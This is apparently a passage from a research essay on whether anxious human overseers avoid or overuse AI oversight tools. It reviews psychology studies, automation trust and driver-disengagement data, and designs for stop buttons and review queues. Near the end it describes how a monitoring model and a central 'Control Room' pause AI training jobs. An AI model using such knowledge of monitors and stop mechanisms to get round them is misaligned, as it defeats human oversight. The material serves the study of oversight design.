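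The anxious students had less computer experience and lower scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and either could have slowed them down. A 1997 study of 229 undergraduates by Mahar, Henderson and Deane addressed part of this problem. According to Powell's summary, computer-anxious students took longer on a computer task even when the study controlled for their experience and general anxiety, and they also avoided computers more.

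In a smaller study from 1998, Brosnan gave 50 undergraduates a computer task and found that the more anxious ones answered fewer items correctly. Powell adds that they also used fewer look-up tables, which is more relevant to oversight than their scores. The more anxious students made less use of an aid even though they were already doing the task, much as an overseer might watch the AI all day without opening the dashboard.

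These results come from studies that found a relation between computer anxiety and performance. Powell counted 35 articles on the subject, and about half found no relation.

### What happened over longer periods

Brosnan's *Modelling Technophobia* (1999) surveyed 147 undergraduates at the beginning and end of a 13-week semester to see what predicted their use of a word processor. Use over the semester depended on how much they had used the program at the start, how much they expected to use it, and how useful they thought it was. Anxiety predicted both initial use and perceived usefulness, so it seems to have affected use over the semester through those two. According to Powell, anxiety was not related to how much students expected to use the program.

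The whole model explained 45 per cent of the variance in use, but most of that could come from old habits continuing, so the model could predict use well even if anxiety contributed little. As an invented example, suppose that anxiety affects initial use with a standardised strength of −0.3 and that initial use affects later use with a strength of 0.5. The indirect effect of anxiety through that path is −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. If another path, through usefulness, contributes −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09, the total is −0.24, which by itself would account for about 6 per cent of the variance.

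The two paths would also differ at work. An employer can control initial use by making every new overseer practise on the tools. Perceived usefulness is harder to control, and an anxious overseer who decides that a dashboard is pointless may go on ignoring it. Brosnan also relied on students' own reports of their use, which anxious people may underestimate.

Rosen and Weil (1995), in *Computer Availability, Computer Experience and Technophobia among Public School Teachers*, examined whether technophobia could explain why teachers used computers so little. The teachers' situation is closer to an overseer's because they were employees with equipment at hand. Powell reports that all 488 teachers worked in schools with computers, but many didn't use them and many were technophobic. Their main worries were the hardware, errors and learning to use the machines. Teachers who used computers less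 were more anxious in every group that Rosen and Weil examined, but other predictors differed between elementary and secondary schools. For example, anxiety was lower where computers were more available, but only among secondary teachers. A formula for finding anxious staff in one workplace might therefore not transfer to another, even within the same profession.

For *Psychological Barriers to Digital Living in Older Adults* (2019), Di Giacomo, Ranieri and colleagues surveyed 117 Italians recruited through senior clubs. People who used technology no more than twice a week averaged 22.2 on a six-item computer anxiety scale, compared with 13.5 for daily users. The gap is large, but the low-use group had only 12 people. The paper also gives an age range of 50 to 67 and a mean age of 69, which cannot both be right.

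The 33 people who said they needed help with technology averaged 19.1 on the technology-anxiety scale, against 12.5 for the 84 who managed alone. An anxious overseer might likewise ask a colleague to stop the system. The overseer's own record would then show under-use even though the colleague had stopped the system in time.

### Would people avoid a control that is part of their job?

Most of these people could choose not to use a computer, but an overseer who makes that choice is failing to do the job. Powell notes that very few studies have looked at whether computer use was compulsory or voluntary, so the literature offers little direct evidence on this difference, which is the weakest point in the inference.

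Glass and Knight invited 30 students from the top third of anxiety scores, and 29 took part for a small amount of course credit after reading a description of the study and giving their consent. If course credit can persuade nearly all anxious students to use a computer, a salary should do at least as well. Perhaps a single supervised session is easier to face than months of responsibility, but outright refusal seems unlikely among overseers.

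Three studies in Powell's review give mixed results on whether anxiety affects how much working adults use computers. Compeau, Higgins and Huff followed 394 subscribers to a Canadian business periodical for a year and found no significant relation between CARS scores and computer use. Howard and Mendelow found seven themes that distinguished non-users, light users and heavy users among 422 business academics, and computer anxiety was not one of them. But Igbaria and Iivari surveyed 450 PC users in Finland and found that more anxious people used computers less.

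Defenders of the avoidance argument have a good reply, though. A job can require an overseer to sit at the screen, but the overseer still has to judge when to intervene. Avoidance can affect that judgement if the overseer never feels quite sure enough to press the button. Attendance records wouldn't show this, and the overseer may honestly regard it as caution. Compulsory computer use is therefore a poor guide to the use of a discretionary control, and the null results among business users are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem.

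But an overseer's duty to intervene also makes avoidance risky. Someone who avoids a word processor faces no danger from it, whereas an overseer who leaves a faulty system running may have to explain why. If anxious people mainly fear looking foolish, they must weigh the embarrassment of a needless stop against that of a missed fault. The avoidance argument works only if the needless stop seems worse, which may be the case in a factory where every stoppage costs money but not in a hospital that has just had a serious accident.

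### Does anxiety reduce use, or does low use cause anxiety?

People who rarely use a machine have good reason to be nervous about it. Powell found 89 articles on computer anxiety and experience or use. In about 80 per cent of them, people with less experience were more anxious, and Powell treats inexperience as a cause of anxiety rather than a result. Hogan cites the meta-analysis by Chua and colleagues as showing that anxiety causes avoidance, but Powell reports only a correlation from it, and Hogan's own survey of older adults found no effect of anxiety on use.

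The studies above don't establish whether anxiety keeps people away from computers. Glass and Knight acknowledge that people might instead become anxious because they know they lack experience and aptitude. Rosen and Weil measured anxiety and use at the same time, as did Di Giacomo and colleagues. Even in Brosnan's semester-long study, anxiety was linked to how much the students were using the word processor at the start.

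Measures of use can mislead too. Fagan, Neill and Wooldridge found that more anxious business students used computers more, but they measured use by time spent in the computer lab and suggested that anxious students took longer to finish. An employer who counted minutes logged in to a dashboard could likewise mistake a slow, worried overseer for a diligent one.

An anxiety score could predict low use of the tools whether anxiety causes the low use or results from it, but the direction affects how useful the score is to an employer. If low use causes the anxiety, a high CARS score is mostly a sign that the overseer lacks practice. The employer could learn as much by asking how often the overseer has used the tool, and the score would lose much of its value once every overseer had done the same drills. If anxiety comes first, it should still hold some people back after equal practice, unless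 it can be reduced, which *An evaluation of two clinically-derived treatments for technophobia* (Brosnan and Thorpe, 2006) found to be possible.

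## The case that anxious overseers intervene too often or switch the AI off

The students Glass, Knight and Brosnan studied had no particular reason to think the computer was wrong. Overseers are needed because the AI may be wrong, and an anxious overseer may be too quick to believe that it is. Contrary to the avoidance argument, research on trust in automation therefore suggests that anxious overseers would trust the AI less, check it more often and take over from it sooner. In the extreme case, they would switch it off or stop working with it.

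In signal detection terms, distrust lowers the criterion. If it lowers c from 0.5 to 0 for the calm overseer in the earlier example, that overseer catches 84 per cent of faulty outputs instead of 69 per cent, but also rejects 16 per cent of sound outputs instead of 7 per cent.

### From anxiety to distrust

Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Scared to Trust?* that anxiety could reduce trust in two ways. Anxious people may give too much weight to what could go wrong. They may also mistake the source of their feeling, so someone tense for an unrelated reason decides the machine is untrustworthy. An employer could address the first kind of distrust by showing overseers how often the AI fails, but this would probably do little for the second.

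The researchers tested the link with 47 people at Ulm University in Germany, whose average age was 27. Participants completed questionnaires on depressiveness, self-esteem, self-efficacy and locus of control, which is how much people think they control what happens to them. They also rated six statements about their feelings at that moment, a short measure of state anxiety. The researchers introduced the driving simulator and its automated system after participants had completed these measures.

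After a few minutes of manual practice, participants drove on a simulated motorway for about five minutes. They switched on the automation after the first minute, and the car overtook other vehicles several times. At one point the system prompted them to drive manually because of roadworks. Half of the participants experienced a malfunction as part of a separate experiment. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the system on seven statements.

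The more anxious participants trusted the system less. The correlation was −0.40, so anxiety accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in trust. In the path model the effect was −0.41, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.06, so the true effect could be very large or too small to matter much to an employer.

Participants with more self-esteem and self-efficacy trusted the system more, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.29. Anxiety seems to explain much of this. The indirect effect through anxiety was 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.20 for self-efficacy. An effect of 0.25 means that someone one standard deviation above average in self-esteem would report about a quarter of a standard deviation more trust by this route. When Kraus and colleagues put all the traits into one model, only the path from self-esteem remained significant, at 0.18, and the lower end of its interval was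 0.002, barely above zero. Self-esteem and self-efficacy correlated at 0.62, and 47 people are too few to separate traits that overlap so much.

The outcome in this study was reported trust. Participants could take manual control at any time, but the paper does not relate their anxiety to how often they did. The anxiety questionnaire wasn't about technology, so someone who was nervous about taking part in an experiment would have scored as high as someone who was nervous about automated cars. One strength of the study is that participants rated their anxiety before the drive, so a bad drive can't have caused it. Many of the computer-anxiety surveys lack this strength because they measured anxiety and use at the same time.

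### Intervention as a sign of distrust

Many experimenters treat takeovers as a measure of distrust. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe intervention as the behavioural opposite of reliance. A person who intervenes takes back control instead of letting the automation work uncorrected. In studies of an automated parking system, for example, drivers' interventions were associated with distrust of the system.

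In Lee and Moray's work in the 1990s, operators tended to prefer manual control but disliked switching between manual and automated control. An intervention is therefore a sign of distrust strong enough to overcome that reluctance. Not intervening is much weaker evidence of trust, because the operator may have mild doubts that don't seem worth the trouble of switching.

People with milder distrust may check the automation's work before they accept it. An audit dashboard is largely a tool for such checks, so anxious overseers should open it more often than their colleagues do, whereas on the avoidance argument they would open it less often.

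Workload also affects how often overseers intervene. Kohn and colleagues note that busy people may leave automation alone because they have no attention to spare, while people with too little to do may start checking everything. An overseer's interventions could therefore rise in a quiet month without any change in trust. They also find that people's reports of trust do not consistently match their behaviour, which is one reason not to treat the Ulm results as evidence about takeovers.

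### Drivers who take over

Drivers of partly automated cars, much like overseers of AI systems, have to watch the system and take over when it fails. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta about why they switch the automation off. A program then counted how often words for each reason appeared near words for disengaging. Expecting the car to fail, a category that includes discomfort, feeling unsafe and distrust, had 138 mentions, compared with 25 for harsh braking and 17 for frustration and stress. These figures count mentions, not people, and the first category combines feelings with predictions of failure that may have been correct.

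Nordhoff adds that some takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody can know what the car would have done. One driver who had interrupted a turn recalled a passenger saying, "it would have turned, but it looked scary."

The people in these interviews were unlikely to fear technology in general. Nordhoff recruited them through Tesla forums and social media, 91 per cent were men and 30 per cent were engineers. Several described cars that had swerved towards other traffic. Their unease was a reaction to what the car had just done, and a questionnaire about lasting fear of technology would probably not have measured it.

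Embarrassment came up only twice, but one mention complicates the avoidance argument. A driver considered switching the system off near a pedestrian because the car might turn badly and the pedestrian would blame her. Fear of looking foolish can keep an overseer from stopping the AI needlessly, but it can also lead them to stop it early if onlookers will blame them for its mistakes.

### Drivers who switch features off

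The consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners in January 2025 and found that 54 per cent switched off at least one of five driver-assistance features at least some of the time. Speed assistance was the feature most commonly switched off, at 46 per cent, and most of those drivers felt they didn't need it. The figure for lane keeping was 42 per cent, and half of those drivers called it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

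Only the first of those three complaints is close to fear, and it may be justified, because lane keeping can fail to allow for parked cars and cyclists. Eileen, a 75-year-old driver, told Which? that her car had reported an 80 mph limit in a 30 mph zone and that feeling the steering wheel suddenly spin was "terrifying". She was frightened enough to consider buying an old car without the technology, but her fear began with the car's faults.

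Surveys often make it impossible to separate anxiety from annoyance. When the insurer Tempcover asked 2,000 British drivers why they rejected such features, nearly half chose "anxiety or distraction", 41 per cent cited lack of trust and 30 per cent cited irritation, according to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag. Drivers can find a chime distracting without being anxious, so the "anxiety or distraction" figure can't show how common anxiety is.

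Professional drivers also switch off safety systems. In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 56 per cent turned lane keeping off, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). People who drive for a living are unlikely to be more afraid of their vehicles than ordinary car owners are of theirs.

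A study of real cars also gives reason to doubt that anxiety is the main cause. For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) checked the settings of more than 2,000 cars at dealerships around Washington, DC. According to Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts*, lane systems were on in 87 per cent of the cars that had them, up from 51 per cent in a similar study eight years earlier. Drivers' anxiety can hardly have fallen enough in that time to explain the increase.

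However, the designs had changed. In *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points to changes in how the systems alert drivers, since drivers find audible lane alerts annoying. More manufacturers had also moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu, and systems with a menu switch were more likely to be on. Some of those drivers may dislike the feature as much as before but not have looked for the switch.

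Because these features correct the driver, while an overseer corrects the AI, turning lane keeping off is more like switching off the AI system than muting an oversight alert. Drivers can also steer without help, but an overseer may have no manual alternative to an AI that sorts thousands of cases an hour. This should make overseers less likely than drivers to give up on the system.

### Distrust of algorithms in general

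Some people may distrust an AI system simply because it is a machine. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's decisions even when they are better than a human's. The best-known experiments, by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, found this aversion in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Overseers might be especially prone to it because their job is to look for mistakes.

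Later results are less clear. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments with 841 people. In the first, 211 British participants imagined investing part of their income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. The descriptions varied the expected return (3 or 21 per cent) and whether the participant kept the final say. The average choice was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), not significantly different from the neutral 4. Across the experiments, control and benefits mattered more than any default dislike of algorithms. However, participants had not seen the algorithm fail and had no real money at stake. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which surveys this literature, calls resistance to AI advice "neither universal nor stable".

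Aversion may also take the form of caution. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports two experiments in which participants took longer to respond to AI advice than to human advice. A model of their decisions suggested that they required more evidence before either agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, which slows a person down without making rejection more likely. Participants agreed with the AI less than with human advisers only on difficult cases in the second experiment.

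To test whether AI anxiety leads people to reject correct advice, researchers would have to measure anxiety first, show everyone the same advice and count how much of the correct advice each person rejects. The nearest evidence does not come from such a test. *Dual mediating effects of anxiety to use and acceptance attitude* found that among 180 nursing students, AI anxiety correlated at −0.36 with a favourable attitude to AI and at −0.28 with the intention to use it, neither of which is a measure of behaviour. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that people who are anxious about technology trust it less and find it less acceptable, whereas people who are anxious for other reasons ask other humans for more advice. An anxious overseer might therefore consult a colleague instead of the AI.

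Confidence can also lead people to reject an AI's advice. The endoscopists in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 per cent of cases. Experienced examiners were more reluctant to follow the AI, and more confident than the others whether or not it was right. An employer using an anxiety scale to find the people most likely to overrule a sound AI could easily have missed these experts.

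### Catching every fault and still doing harm

Researchers who study advice, including in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), call rejecting correct AI advice "under-reliance". For an overseer, this means overriding the AI too often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75 per cent of the time and participants overrode 30.5 per cent of its advice.

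| | AI wrong (25) | AI right (75) |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant overrides** | 9.7 | 20.8 |
| **Participant accepts** | 15.3 | 54.2 |

Participants responded correctly to 63.9 per cent of the advice, but would have reached 75 per cent by accepting all of it. They overrode 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of only about 0.3.

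An overseer who overrode everything would catch all 25 faults and reject all 75 sound outputs. Whether this is worse than never intervening depends on the costs. Let p be the share of outputs that are faulty, M the cost of missing a fault and K the cost of a needless override. If catching a fault costs nothing, overriding everything is better than accepting everything only when

M/K > (1 − p)/p

A miss must do more than three times as much harm as a needless override if a quarter of outputs are faulty, and more than 99 times as much if one in 100 is faulty. For a sepsis alert, the harm of a needless override (K) includes harm to patients whose treatment is delayed because a nurse dismissed a correct warning.

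A raw count of interventions doesn't show whether an overseer is vigilant or distrustful. Suppose two overseers each override 30 of the same 100 outputs. The first does the job well, catching 22 faults and rejecting 8 sound outputs, while the second catches only 9 faults and rejects 21 sound outputs.

Reassuring the second overseer would not solve the problem either. In the same experiment, more detailed advice combined with explanations raised the share of correct responses from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. Participants had become more willing to accept the AI's mostly correct advice, but no better at spotting its errors. Calming a distrustful overseer might likewise reduce false alarms but increase misses.

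### Distrusting the AI and fearing the controls

Trust only partly explains when people use automation. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers ...*, surveyed 628 users of partly automated cars. While 76 per cent agreed that they disengage the automation when they don't trust it, 68 per cent agreed that they do so when driving is fun. Trust correlated with use at 0.36, which accounts for 13 per cent of the variation. Neuroticism, measured by whether people said they get nervous easily and handle stress badly, correlated with use at −0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent. The true link may be stronger, because the survey excluded people who never used the automation, some of whom may have avoided it out of anxiety.

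Lasting traits have also been poor predictors in experiments. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI assistance. If a trait that concerns trust itself does not predict reliance, an anxiety score is less likely to, because anxiety has to affect reliance through trust.

Anxious people may also distrust themselves, which would weaken this case. Kohn and colleagues explain that operators should intervene only when they trust the automation less than their own ability to do the task by hand. Suppose a person intervenes when S − T > h, where S is self-confidence, T is trust in the AI and h is reluctance to switch to manual control. If a calm overseer has an S of 7, a T of 6 and an h of 2, the gap between S and T is 1, so the overseer leaves the AI alone. If anxiety lowers trust to 4, the gap grows to 3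 and the overseer intervenes. But if anxiety also lowers self-confidence to 5, the gap is 1 again and the overseer doesn't intervene. Fear of the controls would also raise h, making intervention even less likely.

The Ulm results allow a rough check. Anxiety correlated at −0.40 with trust, but at −0.49 with self-efficacy, and self-efficacy and trust correlated at 0.29. With both scores standardised, the correlation between anxiety and the gap is

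(−0.49 + 0.40) / √(2 − 2 × 0.29) ≈ −0.07

Kraus and colleagues measured general self-efficacy rather than confidence in driving, so the figure is only suggestive. Still, the anxious participants doubted themselves at least as much as the car, so there is little reason to expect that they took over more often.

An overseer who distrusts the AI and also fears the controls may use each tool differently. Distrust could lead them to reject too much in a review queue, where the work is private and routine, while fear could keep them from pressing the stop button when they should. A study that added together their use of both tools might then find no effect of anxiety, because the overuse of one would offset the underuse of the other.

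## The case that the job and the tool matter more than the person

Researchers who study the design and law of oversight start from the job, rather than from the overseer's feelings as the avoidance and distrust arguments do. They argue that people intervene when they have the authority, time and information, when stopping the system has few downsides, and when they know that intervening is their duty. If they are right, a calm overseer in a badly designed job will under-use the tools about as much as an anxious one. An employer would then learn more from testing the controls than from giving overseers an anxiety questionnaire.

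### What an overseer needs in order to intervene

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold together.

| Condition | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does, or its effects | The chance to override an output lasts only a split second |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | A warning leaves a few seconds to work out what is wrong |
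| Self-control | The overseer can choose any available action and carry it through | Watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests due weight | A manager who must invite only the best job candidates also has to correct unfairness |

On this account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An overseer who had no power to override the system, or no time to understand a warning, isn't responsible for the harm, however timid they are.

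Sterz and colleagues also give 16 examples of factors that help or hinder oversight. Ten concern the technology or the working environment, and six concern the overseer. Conscientiousness is the only lasting personality trait among the six. The list doesn't include anxiety, but it isn't meant to be complete, and anxiety would fit under self-control. An overseer who decides to press the stop button but can't go through with it fails that condition, as does one who has fallen asleep.

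Anxiety fits more obviously into Gaube and colleagues' account, which distinguishes the overseer's capability from the feasibility of the intervention. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility covers how often intervention is needed, the effort it takes, its financial cost, the damage it could do to reputation, its urgency, the risk of acting wrongly or not at all, and the policies that apply. Willingness includes tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility, and anxiety could affect both.

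Willingness is one of eleven items, but the count doesn't show how much each one matters. Some of the others also depend on the overseer's state of mind. For example, the reputational harm from a stop depends on the workplace, but overseers act on their own estimate of that harm, and an anxious person's estimate may be high.

### The price of pressing stop

An emergency stop can interrupt work at great expense and require a slow restart. People therefore tend to avoid it and let the process run, according to Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. Herrmann asserts this without measuring it, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose that a stop costs K whether or not the system is faulty, and that it prevents harm M if the system is faulty. If p is the overseer's estimate of the chance of a fault, stopping is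 worthwhile when

p > K/M

If the harm would cost £100,000 and a restart £40,000, a calm overseer should let the system run until they are 40 per cent sure that something is wrong. An overseer who had serious doubts but stayed below that threshold would do nothing, and in the log they would look the same as someone who avoided intervening out of anxiety.

Herrmann's remedy is a pause that is easy to reverse. Some truck drivers switch off their braking assistant because it can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front of them, and they sometimes forget to switch it on again. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so. The system stays active in the background, so it doesn't need to restart. If a pause costs £1,000, the threshold in the example falls from 40 per cent to 1 per cent.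 The automatic return also prevents forgetful drivers from leaving the assistant off all day.

Some systems are harder to pause. Perez explains that a chemical plant's running process controls heat and pressure, so an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent. Trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Making a system easy to stop also invites needless stops. A British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider.

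Two incidents on one Boston escalator allow a rough before-and-after comparison. After Steven McCluskey's death on the escalator, which nobody stopped for more than twenty minutes, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another rider, and someone used the stop within about two minutes. Riders are unlikely to have become braver in five months. The most likely change was in what they knew, though news of the death may have had more effect than the campaign, and one incident is weak evidence.

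### Permission to stop, and blame for stopping wrongly

Perez argues that a stop button is not enough to stop a system. Somebody also has to decide who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. Article 14 of the AI Act leaves these questions open, and an overseer who presses the button without answers to them takes a personal risk.

Perez's analysis of AI incidents suggests that the gap in authority is common. Where deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores caused harm, there was often a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. In incidents involving vehicles and robots, there was usually no means of stopping them. These findings favour the design view, but incident reports are unlikely to record how nervous anyone was, so a study based on them will find legal and technical gaps more easily than personal ones.

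Oil refineries show how an employer can divide authority over emergency shutdowns. US federal law assigns these shutdowns to "qualified operators", while a worker who notices the danger has only a right to refuse work that could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Recommending a shutdown presumably takes less nerve than ordering one, so the rule may help anxious employees most.

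Rules about blame can discourage intervention as well. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a front-line worker who takes the blame for a system they don't really control. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but warn that requiring a report after every override could backfire, because overseers who can't think of a good explanation for rejecting an output may accept it instead. Nurse Melissa Beebe's worry about discipline was of this kind.

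Even clear authority and a clear duty don't ensure that people intervene. When an aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, pilots are supposed to abandon the landing and try again, which is called going around. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report in which pilots went around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Pilots have the controls, the authority and the training, so this result counts against any version of the design view that relies on formal rules alone. It doesn't help the avoidance argument much either, because fear of the controls can hardly explain why pilots didn't go around in the other 97 per cent. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

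Sometimes people notice a problem but misread it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure inside a building, and the operators attributed it to a familiar condensation problem. A release of toxic gas killed four workers. More courage would not have helped the operators, because they thought they already knew the cause.

### Queues that outrun their reviewers

Review queues have a different weakness because they can hold more items than people have time to check. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with experience of grading checked 82 test answers that an AI had marked. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they later agreed that this was unachievable. They described feeling frustrated, stressed,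 bored or useless, and they disagreed about who was responsible for mistakes.

When the groups then designed their own interfaces, two of the four left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that reviewers would not slip back into grading. All four added ways to sort or group the answers so that a reviewer could start with borderline or unusual cases. The workshops collected experiences and ideas but didn't measure how many errors people caught, so they can't show that these designs work better.

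One participant felt bad about correcting marks that were too generous: "if I did not change it, they would have more points". This reluctance to intervene came from sympathy for the student who would lose the points, not from any feeling about technology, so no technology-anxiety scale would measure it.

Reviewers who can't check everything tend to rely on the AI, a tendency called automation bias. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is most likely when a system is usually right, because people then have good reason to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Automation bias can occur without fear, and a relaxed overseer may be more prone to it than a worried one.

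The layout of a queue can make the bias worse. Officials in Catalonia use an algorithm called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an interface with one button to validate the algorithm's assessment and another to modify it. Users never have to state their own judgement, so the algorithm's assessment probably acts as an anchor. They agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

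Users disagreed with the algorithm in 3.2 per cent of cases. If it flagged more than about 4 per cent of prisoners (0.032 / 0.82), users must have accepted some of the mistaken flags, even if every disagreement was with a mistaken flag. But a high-risk score can be reasonable for a prisoner who then stays out of trouble, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the accepted assessments a careful reviewer should have changed.

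Employers can try to keep reviewers from anchoring on the AI's judgement by having them record their own first. Sterz and colleagues also mention making people think about a case for a while before they decide, which seems to help somewhat but makes them like the system less. They point out that a badly designed job can also lead to over-use of the intervention tools, since overseers may override outputs just to feel needed. Someone reading the log could mistake those overrides for distrust of the AI when the cause was boredom.

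### Adjusting the wrong recommendations

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that permission to intervene can make decisions worse. They asked 292 people to predict how others had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. Participants could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. Some had to accept it unchanged, while others could adjust it.

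*Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own summary on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that the participants were students at ETH Zurich and that the two sources gave almost identical recommendations. Participants knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. When they could not make adjustments, they chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points and made participants more confident in their predictions.

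Participants adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less often than the human ones, although both sources recommended nearly the same numbers. This fits automation bias, but participants had chosen the source themselves, and those who chose the algorithm may already have trusted it more.

They were also less likely to adjust a recommendation when it was further from the truth, whether it came from the algorithm or a person, and their adjustments to bad recommendations tended to be smaller. Overall, the adjustments reduced accuracy, although the drop after algorithmic advice was not statistically significant.

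An invented example shows why accuracy suffers. Suppose one recommendation is 5 points too high and another is 30 points too high, so the average error is 17.5. A participant who doesn't know which way to adjust moves the first by 10 points. Its error stays at 5 if they move it down and rises to 15 if they move it up, so the expected error is 10. If they leave the second recommendation alone, the average expected error across the two is now 20. If they had instead made the same blind adjustment to the second recommendation, its error would have become 20 or 40, which is still 30 on average. An uninformed adjustment increases error on average only when it is bigger than the existing error, so it harms good recommendations most.

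In signal detection terms, people who intervene less on the worst outputs than on the better ones have a sensitivity below zero. Reassuring the participants or encouraging them to intervene would not have solved this problem, because they lacked the information to tell which recommendations were bad. Trained overseers usually know more about their field than students know about strangers' test scores, so their sensitivity should be higher. The experiment still gives a reason to check what information overseers can see before asking how they feel about the technology.

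### Dashboards that nobody has time to read

Overseers need time more than courage to use an audit dashboard. In their example of a hospital that uses AI to read head scans, Gaube and colleagues list time allocated to reviewing AI outputs as one of the organisational conditions for oversight. A safety officer without that time will miss scheduled log-ins whatever their temperament. Gaube and colleagues also warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found another risk, which is that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other.

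There is little direct evidence on dashboards, but some participants in the grading workshops felt so responsible for the results that they were willing to finish checking at the weekend or in their free time. If an employer sets no hours for reading a dashboard, the people who read it will be those who feel this way, so poor design could increase the effect of personality.

### A stop that doesn't wait for one person

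An organisation can also make intervention depend less on one overseer's nerve. In November 2026 OpenAI described Control Room, a central system that tracks the computing jobs in its research and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of models in training and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or pauses the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identity to Control Room, and the job's next request for output fails. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all requests fail until it is working again.

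The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so they do not include the time a hesitant person might take to decide. People also have to decide how serious a problem must be before the monitor acts alone. But fewer stops then depend on a single employee weighing the downsides of an interruption while colleagues watch.

Another OpenAI rule changes what happens when staff hesitate. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false positive, the flagged process stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules used a similar principle. A driver whose train set off a warning charge on the track had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat the silence as a sign of danger.

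Under such a rule, an overseer who puts off the decision causes a stop. Hesitation that would lead to a miss with an ordinary stop button would lead to a false alarm here. An anxiety score that predicted under-use at one company could therefore predict over-use at another, even if the overseers were equally anxious and behaved the same way.

### Overseers who share a design

Even if design determines how often overseers intervene on average, individual overseers could still differ widely. Anthropic's testers all faced the same kind of approval prompt, and about one in seven refused the dangerous command. Some of that difference came from luck or attention, but willingness to intervene may also have played a part.

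Anxiety probably matters most when stopping is expensive. Suppose an anxious overseer thinks a stop costs twice as much as it does. In the earlier example, where a restart costs £40,000 and the harm would cost £100,000, this overseer waits until they are 80 per cent sure of a fault, while a calm one waits until 40 per cent. With the £1,000 pause, the thresholds are 2 and 1 per cent. If overseers' estimates during real faults are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the anxious overseer steps in for 20 per cent of faults and the calm one for 60 per cent when a restart is needed, compared with 98 and 99 per cent when a pause is enough.

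| Tool | Calm overseer | Anxious overseer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with costly restart | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Pause that is easy to reverse | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

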